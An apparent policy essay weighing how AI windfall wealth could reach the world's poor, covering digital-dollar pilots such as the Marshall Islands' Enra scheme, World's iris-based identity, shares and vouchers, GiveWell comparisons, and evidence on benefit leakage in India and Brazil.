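The best-known measurement from Kenya comes from a 2021 pilot with young online workers. Mercy Corps Ventures, the investment arm of the aid charity Mercy Corps, reported that stablecoins cut fees on payments of around $5 from about 29% to 2%. The gain looks real, but the pilot compared stablecoins with services that handle tiny international payments badly. A large cash programme sending $20 million would avoid most of those fees anyway by converting its dollars in bulk, so stablecoins should save it a much smaller share of each payment than they would save a migrant sending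 $20 home.

New networks also make more sense where ordinary banking is failing. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that in Pacific island states, where banks are leaving and cash is expensive to distribute, digital payments are replacing banking services that no longer meet basic needs.

### Trials in the Marshall Islands and elsewhere

The Marshall Islands, a Pacific country of about 42,000 people at its 2021 census, has tested this idea within its national basic income scheme, Enra. Every citizen who lives in the country qualifies. Marianas Business Journal's *Marshall Islands abuzz over universal basic income program* reported that the scheme began in November 2025 with a payment of $201.92 to each of 33,119 citizens. Most of the money comes from a trust fund set up under the country's agreement with the United States.

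Recipients can choose a phone wallet called Lomalo, which holds a digital dollar called USDM1. USDM1 is technically a government bond, fully backed by US Treasury bills and cash. The Stellar Development Foundation, which supports the ledger that USDM1 uses, gave a multimillion-dollar grant for its development. The foundation emphasises that people on remote atolls could get their money instantly instead of waiting for a ship to bring cash.

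Hardly anyone received the early payments this way. The social security agency's administrator told Island Times (2026) that the agency made no wallet payments in the first round. It planned about 100 for the second, out of roughly 37,000 expected recipients. The trust fund permits only bank deposits and paper cheques, so anyone who wanted digital dollars had to have a cheque issued and converted, and officials kept the voided cheque for auditors. In March 2026 the wallet's developers were still testing ways to turn the balance into cash, and only a few local businesses were trying out the wallet.

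The basic income has worked considerably better than its digital option. Nematova and Ryu report in *Beyond Cash* that by August 2026 it was paying 40,714 people $215.85 each. They caution that some people may still find it hard to use a payment recorded as delivered, because connections, trust and digital skills vary across the islands.

The scheme also shows how much an accurate count matters when a fixed sum is shared equally. Enrolment rose by 23% between the first two payments, so each person's share fell to about $160 until the World Bank added money. Officials then checked the list against immigration records and removed about 410 people, about 1% of the list, who had been abroad for more than 90 days without a valid reason (Johnson, 2026, *Enra payments were made at the ECC Gym on March 27*). They used ordinary travel data and no iris scans. But this was a small state that only had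 to count people within its own borders, so the result is little evidence of how well everyone on earth could be counted.

GoodDollar, which the trading company eToro launched in 2020, is closer to a worldwide dividend. Users prove that they are unique with a face scan on their own phone and can claim a small amount of a cryptocurrency every day. Several hundred thousand people around the world have signed up. Daily claims have typically been worth around a US cent each, or less than $4 a year, because the money comes mainly from returns on supporters' deposits. GoodDollar shows that software can pay tiny sums across many countries at little cost. But because each account is worth so little, it provides almost no evidence of how the face check would withstand organised fraud if accounts were worth $264 a year.

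Aid programmes have paid larger amounts. In 2020 Venezuela's opposition, which the United States then recognised as the government, used the stablecoin USDC to send about $100 a month for three months to some 60,000 health workers. The payments bypassed the banks that President Nicolás Maduro controlled. This is the best evidence that digital dollars can reach people whose rulers oppose the transfer. The programme still needed a foreign government's permission, in the form of a US Treasury licence to release the money, which was in the United States. Recipients also needed a working exchange to turn the USDC into something they could spend.

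In December 2022, the UN refugee agency began a pilot in Ukraine that used an existing network to pay out cash. People displaced by the war received USDC on their phones and could collect cash from MoneyGram, a money transfer company with about 4,500 locations in the country. This suits people on the move, who may not want to carry cash or may have lost access to a bank, but it depends on thousands of staffed counters already being in place.

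### Courts, consent and control of the list

World has met legal resistance in many of the places where it sought users. Kenya suspended it in August 2023, shortly after its launch. In May 2025 Kenya's High Court ordered World to delete the biometric data it had collected there. The court found that World had skipped a required data protection assessment and obtained consent improperly by offering tokens. Biometric Update reported that members of parliament later wanted proof of the deletion. Indonesia also suspended World in May 2025. Regulators in Spain, Argentina and Hong Kong acted too, according to Fox Business' *Sam Altman's iris-scanning technology launches in US*, and Hong Kong's regulator called the data collection "excessive and unnecessary".

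World replies that the Orb does not keep images of people's eyes and that the company stores no personal or biometric data, as Fortune (2025) reported. Splitting the codes makes this reply stronger than it was in 2023, but it mainly addresses fears of a leak, and the Kenyan court objected to how World obtained the data. The orders also weaken the case for going around governments. An Orb needs a physical location and an operator, and the police can remove both the machine and the operator. People under a hostile government might receive digital dollars in secret, but they could not easily enrol. World's app can now be downloaded in more than 150 countries, but people still have to visit an Orb to prove they are unique humans, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026).

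Critics describe the token grants as bribes for sensitive data, an objection set out in The Conversation in 2023. Kenyans who signed up that year received tokens worth roughly $50. Defenders can fairly answer that every cash programme asks for personal information, and that India's benefits often depend on the same kind of biometric scan. But a large dividend would make refusal much harder, because somebody who lives on $3 a day can hardly turn down $264 a year to protect her privacy. A funder could offer another way to enrol, such as a passport or a village committee, but would then have to find the people who enrolled both ways.

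**Sold and rented accounts.** An iris scan can show that an account had a unique owner on the day it was opened, but not who controls it a year later. Idena, a smaller network, asked people to solve puzzles at the same moment to prove they were human, and paid them between $2 and $14 for half an hour's work every one to three weeks. By May 2022, 23 operators controlled at least 40% of the accounts and collected almost half the rewards. World can ask users to repeat a face check on their phones, which would stop a buyer who has only the phone, but not a boss, husband or broker who has the owner sit in front of the camera and then takes the money. Repeat checks are still necessary to stop relatives from collecting payments for people who have died.

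**Private control.** Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption* notes that Tools for Humanity is the only distributor of Orbs, though the company says it eventually wants others to distribute them and issue World IDs. The company could also fail. InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian news site, reported that Tools for Humanity began laying off staff in June 2026, after several executives had left, including its heads of information security and privacy. Supporters answer that the public list would survive the company, and that a state can abuse an identity system too, as some governments and aid agencies already have with biometric data. The venture investor Matt Harris told Fortune (2024) that India's state identity system seemed to be the inspiration for World. But India's system is subject to courts and voters, though imperfectly, while World's users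 have no comparable way to overrule the people who run it.

World keeps the private key on a smartphone, so people without one can't use it on their own, whereas M-Pesa works on the cheapest handset. A funder could supply smartphones, but even a cheap one costs more than a yearly payment of $27. Letting a shopkeeper or charity hold the keys would save money but give somebody else control of the account. World also enrols only adults, so parents would have to collect for their children, and the network has no record of who the parents are.

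### What the network would replace

Even a fully working network would cover only part of the route from a funder to a recipient:

| Step | What the network supplies | What it borrows |
|---|---|---|
| Finding people | An app and Orb locations | Local staff, and surveys if only the poor qualify |
| Checking identity | A worldwide list of unique people | Legal permission to scan, and records of births and deaths |
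| Opening an account | A wallet on a smartphone | Phone networks, internet access and electricity |
| Sending the money | Near-instant transfer of digital dollars | Issuers whose reserves sit in banks and government debt |
| Getting cash | Little so far | Exchanges, mobile money agents and MoneyGram counters |
| Fixing mistakes | App support and account recovery | Offices, courts and people who speak the local language |

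The network does most for people whose own government will not recognise or pay them, provided that they can get to an Orb to have their irises scanned. It does very little to direct money to the poorest, because an iris code contains no information about income. A funder who wanted to pay only people living on less than $3 a day would still have to estimate their income from other evidence, such as what their roofs are made of.

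## The case for sharing something other than cash

Supporters of government programmes, GiveDirectly and World disagree about who should deliver the money, but they all want to give people money. Two objections to this would remain even if the payments reached every adult on earth in full. Some critics fear that regular payments would leave people dependent on whoever owns the AI, and they want to spread the ownership instead. Others think that vaccines or better teaching would do more good for the same sum.

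### Payments that can shrink

The best-developed argument about power is in *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, by Saffron Huang, who studies AI's effects on society at Anthropic, and Sam Manning, who works at the Centre for the Governance of AI. They point out that governments now need their citizens' work and taxes, which gives citizens some influence. If AI produced most of the wealth, a government could fund itself from a few companies, and people who depended on its payments would have little to bargain with if it cut those payments.

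Supporters of predistribution want to give people the means to earn an income before inequality sets in. Those means include education, electricity, internet access, computing power and financial assets. Giving financial assets to everybody is called universal basic capital. The supporters' main precedent is the GI Bill of 1944, which offered American veterans education, home loans and business loans. It helped create a large middle class, but banks and local officials shut many Black veterans out of the loans. Programmes that hand out assets can therefore also miss people they are meant to reach.

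Timing matters a great deal to this argument. Huang and Manning criticise the Windfall Clause because the owners of AI may be powerful enough to avoid paying by the time the money is due. This criticism is partly unfair, since firms would sign the Clause early to prevent this, but someone would still have to enforce it against a company that earned more than 1% of world output. Huang and Manning also accept that a basic income could count as predistribution if it began early enough for people to invest it.

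Oil states are the usual comparison, because their governments can also manage without taxing most citizens. The political scientist Michael Ross studied 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that oil wealth was associated with less democracy, partly because governments with oil taxed people less. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo later studied much longer periods and found no such general effect. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and it now taxes oil profits at 78% and saves the money in a public fund. A country's institutions when the windfall arrives probably matter more than the windfall itself.

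Rulers who don't need taxes often pay their citizens anyway. In early 2011, as protests spread through the Arab world, Kuwait granted every citizen 1,000 dinars, about $3,500. Saudi Arabia cut public employees' allowances in 2016 after oil prices fell, then restored them within months amid public discontent. Fear of unrest evidently gives citizens some leverage even without taxes or elections. Noncitizens have much less, and Kuwait's grant excluded the foreign workers who made up most of its residents.

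A payment can also lose value without being cut. In 2010, Iran, another oil state, began paying nearly all its people 455,000 rials a month, then worth about $45. The government left the amount unchanged for years, and by the end of 2018 inflation and a falling currency had reduced its value to less than $5 at the market exchange rate.

In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) think the worry about dependence may be "too fatalistic", because nearly every rich country already makes large transfers to people whose labour isn't highly valued, including the old, the disabled and the destitute. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI and robots that can do essentially all human work.) Rich taxpayers enforce these transfers on one another, because each helps fund a legal system that punishes anyone who cheats or stops paying.

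This reply is good for a payment within one country but much weaker for a payment across borders. Pensioners vote, and most other voters have ageing parents and expect to grow old themselves. The rich countries of the OECD spend around 8% of their output on public pensions, while the main donors gave 0.37% of their national income in foreign aid in 2023, before the large cuts of 2025. If those figures are any guide, a farmer in Kenya has far more reason to worry about a shrinking dividend than a pensioner in Ohio does.

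### Owning the capital

Trammell and Ho rank schemes for sharing AI wealth by how much control they give people over capital. Philanthropy gives them none. A basic income gives them a little, because they can vote for the politicians who tax and regulate the companies. With a public wealth fund, their government also has a shareholder's influence and collects dividends wherever the companies move. People who own shares personally can vote those shares and collect dividends without going through the state.

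The order changes somewhat for people abroad, as the right-hand column shows:

| Scheme | Control for an American, if the AI firm is American | Control for a Kenyan |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | None | None |
| Basic income paid from US taxes | A vote for the government that taxes the firm | None |
| Public wealth fund | A vote for the government that holds the shares | A vote in Kenya, if Kenya's fund holds shares |
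| Personally owned shares | Votes and dividends of her own | The same, if the United States respects foreign owners |

A basic income paid to Kenyans from American taxes is as precarious as a gift. The case for owning a stake in AI is therefore strongest for people in countries without AI firms, although most of its advocates are thinking of their fellow citizens. Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI* (2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a one-off 50% tax on AI labs and that Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, wanted the government to take half their equity. OpenAI has proposed a Public Wealth Fund with a stake for "every citizen". According to Gardels's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, Altman has suggested filling such a fund with an annual levy of 2.5% of large companies' market value, payable in shares.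 OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes the company's ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory".

The shares may not bring much control. Even if people in extreme poverty received Anthropic's whole public benefit fund as shares, about $87 each, they would together hold only 5% of the company. The shares might also carry no votes. LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* predicts this for any deal between Trump and the AI companies, and adds that a later administration could unwind such a deal. Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) argue in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* that a government that owns shares in AI companies has a reason to favour them. They would therefore rather tax the companies' energy use and build publicly owned AI.

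Trammell and Ho imagine an extreme form of control in which citizens own particular machines and can switch them off, much as workers can strike. They admit that this may sound cartoonish and that a badly designed version would be very dangerous. But the example shows how little practical power a small shareholding gives by comparison.

Poor countries could also invest in AI. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked what countries such as India and Nigeria should do, Trammell advised them to start now, either through national funds or by subsidising their citizens' purchases of shares. But it is hard to know what to buy. Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind, contrasted electricity, whose benefits went mostly to the businesses and households that used it, with social media, where the platforms kept most of the gains. A fund that holds a little of every large company will do well if AI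 resembles electricity, but if AI resembles social media, the fund has to hold the few companies that keep the gains, and these may not include today's leaders.

Shares also pay out slowly. At a 4% annual return, a person would need $6,600 of shares to receive the $264 a year from the earlier Windfall Clause example. For 847 million people, that comes to $5.6 trillion, nearly four times what Anthropic was worth when it listed. Trammell expects much higher returns once AI can automate a lot of work. At 30% a year, each person would need only $880 of shares, or about $745 billion in total. This smaller sum would be enough only if returns rise that high and the fund owns the companies that earn them, and people would still need money for food in the meantime.

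Trammell and Ho list three possible reasons for sharing ownership instead of giving people cash and letting them buy shares if they want to. People may save too little, widely spread ownership may protect everyone from a few very powerful owners, and a large fund may invest and vote more cheaply than millions of individuals can. The first reason is weak for someone living on $3 a day, who may well earn more from a goat or a sewing machine than from an American share. The other two are stronger, but they support a pooled fund at least as much as personal accounts.

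### What Russians and Czechs did with their vouchers

Two governments have tried giving a whole population a stake in its industry. Russia began handing out privatisation vouchers in October 1992. Nearly all of its 148 million people, children included, received one with a face value of 10,000 roubles. They could exchange it for shares at an auction, put it into an investment fund or sell it. Millions sold, typically for $4 to $20, because they needed the money and had no good way to tell what a share in a Soviet factory was worth. Hundreds of funds collected vouchers, and some of those funds vanished. Managers and workers could buy 51% of their own companies on favourable terms, which often left the managers in charge.

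Russia's vouchers were only partly responsible for the rise of its oligarchs. Several of the richest gained control of large oil and metals companies later, in the rigged "loans for shares" auctions of 1995. But owning a voucher gave ordinary Russians no way to stop them.

Czechoslovakia made quick sales harder. In its first round, in 1992, about 8.5 million adults each paid 1,035 crowns, roughly a week's wages, for a book of points that they could bid for shares but could not legally sell. Most people handed their points to investment funds, which ended up with around 70% of the total. The best known, Harvard Capital and Consulting, promised a tenfold return and had no connection with Harvard University. Under weak laws, the people who controlled funds and companies could move assets into their own businesses, which they did so often that Czechs named the practice "tunnelling".

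Banning sales was therefore not enough to keep ordinary people in control. Shares in a listed AI company would be safer than a voucher in some ways, since they have a public price and American law requires the company to publish its accounts. But a hungry person would still have a good reason to sell. Her sale does no harm if the aim is to relieve poverty, because she gets cash when she wants it. Large-scale sales would, however, defeat the aim of keeping power widely spread, and banning them would stop the poorest owners from using their most valuable possession.

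Giving people personal shares requires everything that a cash payment needs, including a list of recipients. Russia could hand out vouchers within months because it had residence records and a state savings bank with branches across the country. A worldwide scheme would also have to trace each owner's heirs when the owner died. A 2% dividend on $87 of shares would be $1.74 a year, and fees could take much of that. A national fund wouldn't need a list of recipients until it began paying individuals, but it would leave the government in charge of the money.

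### More good from the same dollar

Critics who care mainly about value for money ask how much good each dollar does, whether or not they object to dependence. GiveWell's *GiveDirectly’s Cash for Poverty Relief Program* (2024) contains the best-known comparison. GiveDirectly's main programme sends about $1,000 to each household in poor parts of five African countries. GiveWell, which recommends charities by how much good they do per dollar, rates the programme at about 30–40% as cost-effective as the next grant it would otherwise make.

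To compare different kinds of benefits, GiveWell converts them into a common unit, equal to doubling one person's consumption for one year. In its model for Rwanda, donating $1 million to cash transfers produces about 11,000 units. Just over half come from recipients' own consumption, a third from extra spending that reaches their neighbours, and the rest from fewer child deaths and other effects. Each unit costs about $91 through cash, but would cost very roughly $30 through GiveWell's next-best grants, many of which fund cheap ways of preventing child deaths.

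Reasonable people could disagree with the judgements behind these figures. GiveWell discounted a Kenyan trial's large estimate of the gains to neighbours. Using the full estimate would make the value of cash much higher, but still only roughly 40–60% of the next grant's. The comparison also depends on how many extra years of income are worth as much as saving a life. GiveWell bases its answer on surveys of donors, its own staff, and people in Kenya and Ghana, and says the surveys have significant limitations.

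The economists who wrote for CGD would fund vaccines, treatment for severe wasting (the most dangerous form of malnutrition) and better teaching alongside cash. They put new vaccines at one to ten times the value of GiveWell's cash benchmark. But GiveWell now puts GiveDirectly's cash programme at three to four times its original benchmark. If the vaccine range uses that same benchmark, the vaccines at the low end do less good per dollar than GiveDirectly's programme.

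The options differ enormously in how much money they can absorb. These are CGD's figures:

| Use | Cost |
|---|---|
| Malaria vaccination through Gavi, the vaccine alliance | $4–5 billion by 2030 |
| Small rewards for completing vaccination in India, Indonesia and Tanzania | Up to $600 million a year |
| Treating 10 million severely wasted children | $450 million a year |
| Catch-up classes for schoolchildren who cannot read | $2.5–3.5 billion, then $600 million a year |
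| "Graduation" programmes where eight charities already work | About $13 billion |
| Continuous cash for everyone in extreme poverty | Roughly $500 billion a year |

The health and teaching programmes would together cost $3 billion to $4 billion a year over four years, at most about a tenth of the low end of Ransohoff's range for AI philanthropy. The list is not exhaustive, and CGD's writers think Gavi, World Bank trust funds and competitive grants could together absorb tens of billions a year. The writers disclose that they have worked closely with some of the charities they recommend, and that one writer chairs the board of a teaching charity. The wasting estimate comes from the International Rescue Committee, which would do the work and expects the cost per child to fall from $67 to $44 as it expands from 600,000 children to 10 million.

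A donor with $1 billion should therefore probably start by funding vaccines and malnutrition treatment. But $100 billion a year would soon meet the funding needs of the best of these programmes, and cash looks much better as a use for the remaining money. GiveWell's comparison is about the next grant, so it is little help in deciding how to spend sums that large.

Defenders of cash also argue that recipients know their own needs better than donors do. The evidence for this is strongest where the alternative is a private good chosen by donors. A graduation programme gives a very poor family an asset such as livestock, along with coaching, some income support and a way to save. Most such programmes raise consumption by $1.30 to $4.30 for each dollar spent, according to CGD. But in a six-country trial, the programme failed in Honduras. Many families there had received chickens that died of disease,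 whereas cash would have let them buy something else.

Freedom of choice is a weaker reason to give cash when the alternative is vaccines. A mother with $264 cannot buy her village a refrigerated supply chain, and she isn't paid for the protection other children get when she vaccinates her own. Many parents start the vaccine schedule but don't finish it, so CGD suggests a reward of $2 a visit. That reward is itself a small cash transfer, and the clinic's register can serve as the list of people to pay.

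The disagreement also depends on whether the windfall is a gift. A donor who wants to do the most good can choose vaccines over cash without wronging anybody. But Yelizarova bases her global dividend on the claim that AI companies built their systems from everyone's data and knowledge. If people are owed the money, whoever owes it cannot settle the debt by spending it on a better cause, so GiveWell's ranking, though a good guide for charity, has little bearing here.

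### Sharing AI itself

In 2024 Sam Altman raised another possibility, giving everybody a share of a future model's computing power, which they could use, resell or donate to cancer research, TechSpot reported. By May 2026 he favoured this "universal basic compute" over a fixed cash payment, according to Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026). If hardware becomes the scarce input, as Growiec and colleagues expect, a fixed share of it could gain value while inflation reduces the value of a fixed payment.

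Lehane (2025), OpenAI's head of policy, makes a more modest proposal in *To get AI right, it should be a right*. Lehane compares AI to electricity and clean water and calls for free, useful tools for everyone, though without unrestricted access to the most advanced systems. OpenAI has an interest in more people using its products. *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age is a Policymercial*, a critique in Tech Policy Press, notes that the company lobbied against a California bill that would have created a public computing cluster. The bill also contained safety rules, which may have been why OpenAI opposed it.

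*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of what non-cash sharing could involve. Funders could subsidise computing power for local developers, who might build tools in languages that the big companies serve badly. Companies could also charge less in poorer countries. In January 2025 a standard ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries, and no leading developer varied its prices by region. That August, OpenAI started selling a cheaper plan in India for 399 rupees (less than $5) a month.

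Many of the poorest people could not use any of this directly. World Bank (2026) figures show 655 million people without electricity, more than 560 million of them in sub-Saharan Africa. SEforALL's *Universal Electricity Access by 2030* projects that 644 million will still lack it in 2030. In 2024, 89 million people gained access, but the number without it fell by only 11.5 million, mainly because populations grew. ITU's *Measuring digital development* (2025) found that 2.2 billion people were offline in 2025. Access is lowest in rural areas. In one survey cited by Dennis and colleagues, 47% of city residents in sub-Saharan Africa were online, compared with 12% of rural residents. People without electricity at home can still use M-Pesa, because they can charge their phones at a shop.

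Clinics and schools could pass on some of the benefit of AI access. A nurse with a connected tablet might diagnose patients better even if the patients don't own phones, and an AI service could answer questions over an ordinary voice call. AI access therefore looks more promising as an addition to public services than as a dividend for individuals.

Governments have so far promised little. At the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, 90 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration that calls affordable connectivity a prerequisite for using AI. The declaration merely takes note of a charter on spreading access to AI, which it describes as voluntary and non-binding (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026). Before the summit, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* had urged India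 to seek a firmer commitment to openly available models and to offer partner countries computing credits on its supercomputers. Wider access also has risks that cash does not, since people could use powerful models for cyberattacks or to help make biological weapons.

Access to AI also does little to address Huang's worry about dependence. Dennis and colleagues see the provider's ability to adjust or withdraw access as needed as an advantage of cloud computing, but it means that someone else can cut off the user's benefit. Altman's option to resell would help the farmer in western Kenya more than the computing power itself, because $20 a month of AI is worth far less to her than $20 in cash. She would almost certainly sell her share, and the buyer would have to pay her through something like M-Pesa.

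## How much of the money is lost on the way

The $318 billion a year that would nearly end extreme poverty is enough only if every payment arrives in full. Supporters of digital payments think this is almost achievable, because money sent straight from a treasury to a person's account passes through no official's hands. The best evidence comes from two Indian experiments in which state governments introduced new payment systems in randomly chosen places first. Theft fell in both, but it had mostly involved falsifying records of who had worked, and a dividend with no work requirement would be open to different kinds of theft.

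### Wages for work nobody did

Both experiments took place in India's rural jobs programme, which promised every rural household up to 100 days of paid manual work a year. A local official recorded who had worked, and the government paid wages according to this record. An official could steal by paying a worker less than she had earned, but overreporting the work was safer. He could claim wages for people he had invented, or for real neighbours who had not worked and never found out that he was using their names.

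Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2016), in *Building State Capacity*, tested whether checking fingerprints would stop this in the state of Andhra Pradesh. (Niehaus also worked on the $318 billion estimate.) The state gave workers a smartcard that stored their fingerprints and was linked to a new bank account. To collect her wages, a worker put the card into a reader and scanned a finger, and an agent who lived in the village handed her the cash. In an area with about 19 million people, a lottery assigned 112 subdistricts to get the cards early and 45 to get them at least two years later.

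The researchers compared official payments with what households said they had received. Where the cards came early, households earned 35 rupees a week more from the programme, a rise of 24%, while government spending hardly changed. The researchers estimated that leakage was 30.7% without the new system and 18% with it. The size of this fall is uncertain, since chance would produce a gap that large about one time in nine even if the cards had no effect. The main difficulty was that households with a job card had 1.9 of them on average, so the researchers had to estimate the total the government had paid each household. The rise in earnings is the firmer result because it does not depend on this estimate.

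The biometric cards made it harder for officials to secretly collect payments in real people's names, because a scan required the person's finger. The share of job cards with payments on record but no money received fell by about a third. Invented households remained as common as before, at around 11% of the sample. Officials could still collect money for people who didn't exist because the state had chosen to keep paying people without cards, and after two years about half of all payments were still made without one.

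The new system also saved time. Collecting a payment had taken almost two hours and took 22 minutes less under the new system. Wages had arrived an average of 34 days after the work and came six to ten days sooner. Within villages that had switched, people without cards got these gains too, but leakage fell only among people with cards. This suggests that fingerprints reduced the theft and that local agents made the service faster, although the comparison was not randomised.

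Other governments may struggle to match these results. VoxDev's *Smartcards for smarter payments* says that Andhra Pradesh was better run than many Indian states and put a lot of political effort into the project.

The experiment also covered monthly pensions for old, widowed and disabled people. These are a better guide to a dividend, because everyone in a category is owed the same sum and nobody has to record any work. Even without the cards, when records were on paper, pensions lost only about 6% of the money, far less than wages did. Almost three quarters of that loss was due to bad lists, which included people who did not exist or had permanently moved away. The cards cut the loss roughly in half.

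### Releasing money only against a list of names

The second experiment, in the poorer state of Bihar, changed how village councils got their wage money from the state but not how workers were paid (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues 2022, *E-governance, Accountability, and Leakage in Public Programs*). One of the five researchers, Santhosh Mathew, was Bihar's senior official for rural development at the time and helped design the reform.

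Under the old system, each council received an advance. When the money ran out, the council certified that it had been spent and asked for more, without listing any workers. Two higher levels of officials had to approve the request. The workers' names often reached the public database months later, and by the time an auditor looked for them, they might have migrated or forgotten the job. Under the new system, a council had to enter each worker's name and pay before it received any wage money, and the transfer was then automatic. Auditors could visit the people on the list while those people still remembered whether they had worked.

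Cutting the higher officials out of the process could have backfired. They had been taking a share of what village officials stole, so without them village officials had more to gain from each theft. In an experiment to find out which effect was stronger, Bihar used the new system in 69 of 195 blocks, an area with 33 million people in all, for seven months from September 2012.

Spending fell by 24% in the blocks with the new system. A survey of almost 10,000 households found no drop in the work people did, and surveyors found the programme's ditches and roads as often there as elsewhere. The researchers also compared the job rolls with a census of the same villages and found that workers missing from the census became about 5% less common on the rolls. Officials have to declare their wealth, and the median declaration was 14% lower where the new system had been in use. Each measure has weaknesses,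 particularly the officials' own declarations, but together they are strong evidence that theft fell.

The workers gained almost nothing, however. The government kept the savings, and wages came later. In the first four months, workers under the new system waited 46 days longer for their pay than workers elsewhere, who waited about 70 days. Village officials had to travel to an office to enter the names, and the bank let small requests pile up before it processed them. Officials who had lost income lobbied against the reform. The only figures available at the time showed lower spending and longer delays, which made the jobs programme appear to be collapsing, and the state abandoned the new system. India later adopted a similar system nationwide. Spending on wages fell by 19% and stayed lower for several years, so officials apparently did not find an easy way around it.

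A windfall fund could learn from both the success and the failure. It should refuse to send a receiving government money without a list of recipients. It should also promise that any savings will go to recipients, which would give them a reason to defend the system when officials attack it.

### How India counts its savings

The Indian government claims much larger savings from direct benefit transfer, its programme of paying benefits into bank accounts and checking recipients' identities digitally. DBT Bharat's *Estimated Benefits/ Gains from DBT and Other Governance Reforms* puts the total at 5.14 trillion rupees by March 2025, or about $60 billion. The government was still using a figure of 4.31 trillion in June 2026, according to New Kerala's *DBT Transforms Welfare* (2026), which matches the official total before its latest addition. Five programmes account for nearly all of the 5.14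 trillion:

| Programme | Claimed savings, billion rupees | Official explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Food rations | 3,130 | 63.6 million ration cards deleted |
| Rural jobs | 749 | 13.2 million job cards deleted |
| Cooking gas | 740 | 40.9 million connections eliminated, 23.8 million customers without subsidy |
| Cash for farmers | 221 | 21.2 million recipients deleted |
| Fertiliser | 187 | 15.8 million tonnes less sold to shops |

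Food rations account for three fifths of the claimed savings, yet nearly all ration recipients collect grain from a shop. Most of the claimed savings therefore come from removing names from lists, which does not depend on paying people digitally.

Deleting a name from the payment list reduces losses only if the person was not entitled to the money. In the earlier hypothetical district, a programme paid $100 each to 300 entitled people and 50 others, and missed 100 more who were entitled. Suppose officials delete all 50 of the wrong recipients, but also 50 entitled people. India's method would count all 100 deletions as savings, for a total of $10,000. Half of that would be money taken from poor people, and the exclusion error would rise from 25% to 37.5%.

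Cooking gas is the best place to check the official figures, because it is the only one of the three largest programmes for which the government has published its method, as the news site The Wire noted. Customers pay the market price for a cylinder and receive the subsidy in their bank accounts. Those who did not register for this lost the subsidy. Scroll.in quoted the petroleum ministry's calculation for the 2014–15 financial year:

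33.4 million connections × 12 cylinders × 369.72 rupees = 148 billion rupees

The ministry assumed that each of these customers would have bought 12 subsidised cylinders, the yearly maximum. India's national auditor, the CAG (2016), considered the national average of 6.27 cylinders a reasonable figure. Using it in the same formula reduces the savings to 77 billion rupees. The ministry also assumed that none of the customers should have received the subsidy. But the CAG cited a market survey in which 77% of customers outside the scheme wanted to join it. They had not joined because they knew too little about it or found the process too long or confusing.

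Cheaper oil explains most of the fall in the gas subsidy. Between April and December 2015, the government spent 233 billion rupees less on it than in the same months of 2014. The CAG attributed 92% of the drop to lower prices, which shrank the subsidy on each cylinder, and 8% to customers buying fewer subsidised cylinders. The effect of oil prices also weakens a broader claim in the Press Information Bureau's *India's DBT* (2025), which credits digital transfers for a fall in subsidies from 16% to 9% of government spending. The bureau's "Welfare Efficiency Index", which nearly tripled in nine years, is not independent evidence of the claimed savings because they make up half of the index.

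Government records obtained by the economist Jean Drèze show that fake and duplicate cards made up less than 13% of the 9.4 million job cards deleted from India's jobs programme in 2016–17, according to The Wire. Officials in Jharkhand, a poor state, cancelled hundreds of thousands of ration cards as "fake" in 2017. In *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, Drèze cites survey data from the smartcard researchers showing that most of these cards belonged to real households.

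Large numbers of workers are still being dropped from the rolls of India's jobs programme. When a new law replaced the programme in July 2026, the number of registered workers fell by 6.8 million in 15 days, according to LibTech India's *Sharp Fall in Worker Rolls During the Transition from MGNREGA* (2026). The number of active workers, those who had worked in the programme within the last few years, fell by about 2.6 million. LibTech India, a group that monitors public services, compared totals on two dates, so it could not tell why each person had left the rolls. Some may have died or moved, but similar falls came with earlier rounds of digital checks.

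Even a correct deletion may not reduce spending. The Department of Food and Public Distribution told parliament in *Operational Efficiency of PDS* (2025) that data checks had flagged 29.4 million suspicious cases in the ration lists and that states had deleted about 12.4 million of them. The department said this made room for other eligible people, because the law caps the number of recipients. Giving a dead person's place to a hungry family improves the programme but doesn't lower its cost.

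India's reforms have almost certainly prevented a good deal of theft, since Bihar's results and the national fall in wage spending are hard to explain otherwise. But the official savings total does not measure how much. RUPE's critique, *Spurious Claims of Giant Fiscal Savings; Grim Realities*, notes that the government did not survey how much money was leaking before the reforms began. A windfall fund should pay for such a survey first and then visit a random sample of the people whose names officials delete.

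### Brazil paid first and checked later

Brazil's emergency aid of 2020 is the best example of a government enrolling tens of millions of people at once. The president signed the law on 2 April. Caixa, a state bank, opened enrolment through an app and a website five days later and made the first payments on 9 April. By the end of the month it had paid about 50 million people. Around 68 million people, almost a third of the population, received money that year, and the programme cost roughly 290 billion reais ($57 billion) in total. Most recipients got 600 reais (then about $115) a month at first, and single mothers got double. The government halved the payments in September.

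Poor families who already received Bolsa Família, Brazil's main cash benefit, did not need to apply, and the government used its social registry to find other poor people. Everyone else, mostly informal workers, declared their own income and household members. A state data company compared the declarations with tax, payroll and pension records. These could show that a person who claimed to be unemployed was a civil servant, but they contained nothing about a street vendor's earnings or who lived in her house.

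The Federal Court of Accounts, which audits the national government, estimated that about 7 million people had received money they were not entitled to. It put improper payments at about 54 billion reais, nearly a fifth of the total. Early checks found that recipients included more than 73,000 people on the military payroll. Criminals also enrolled with other people's tax numbers and took their payments.

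Much of this was inclusion error. The money reached living Brazilians through working accounts, but they earned too much or wrongly claimed the double payment for single mothers, so better payment technology would have prevented few of these errors.

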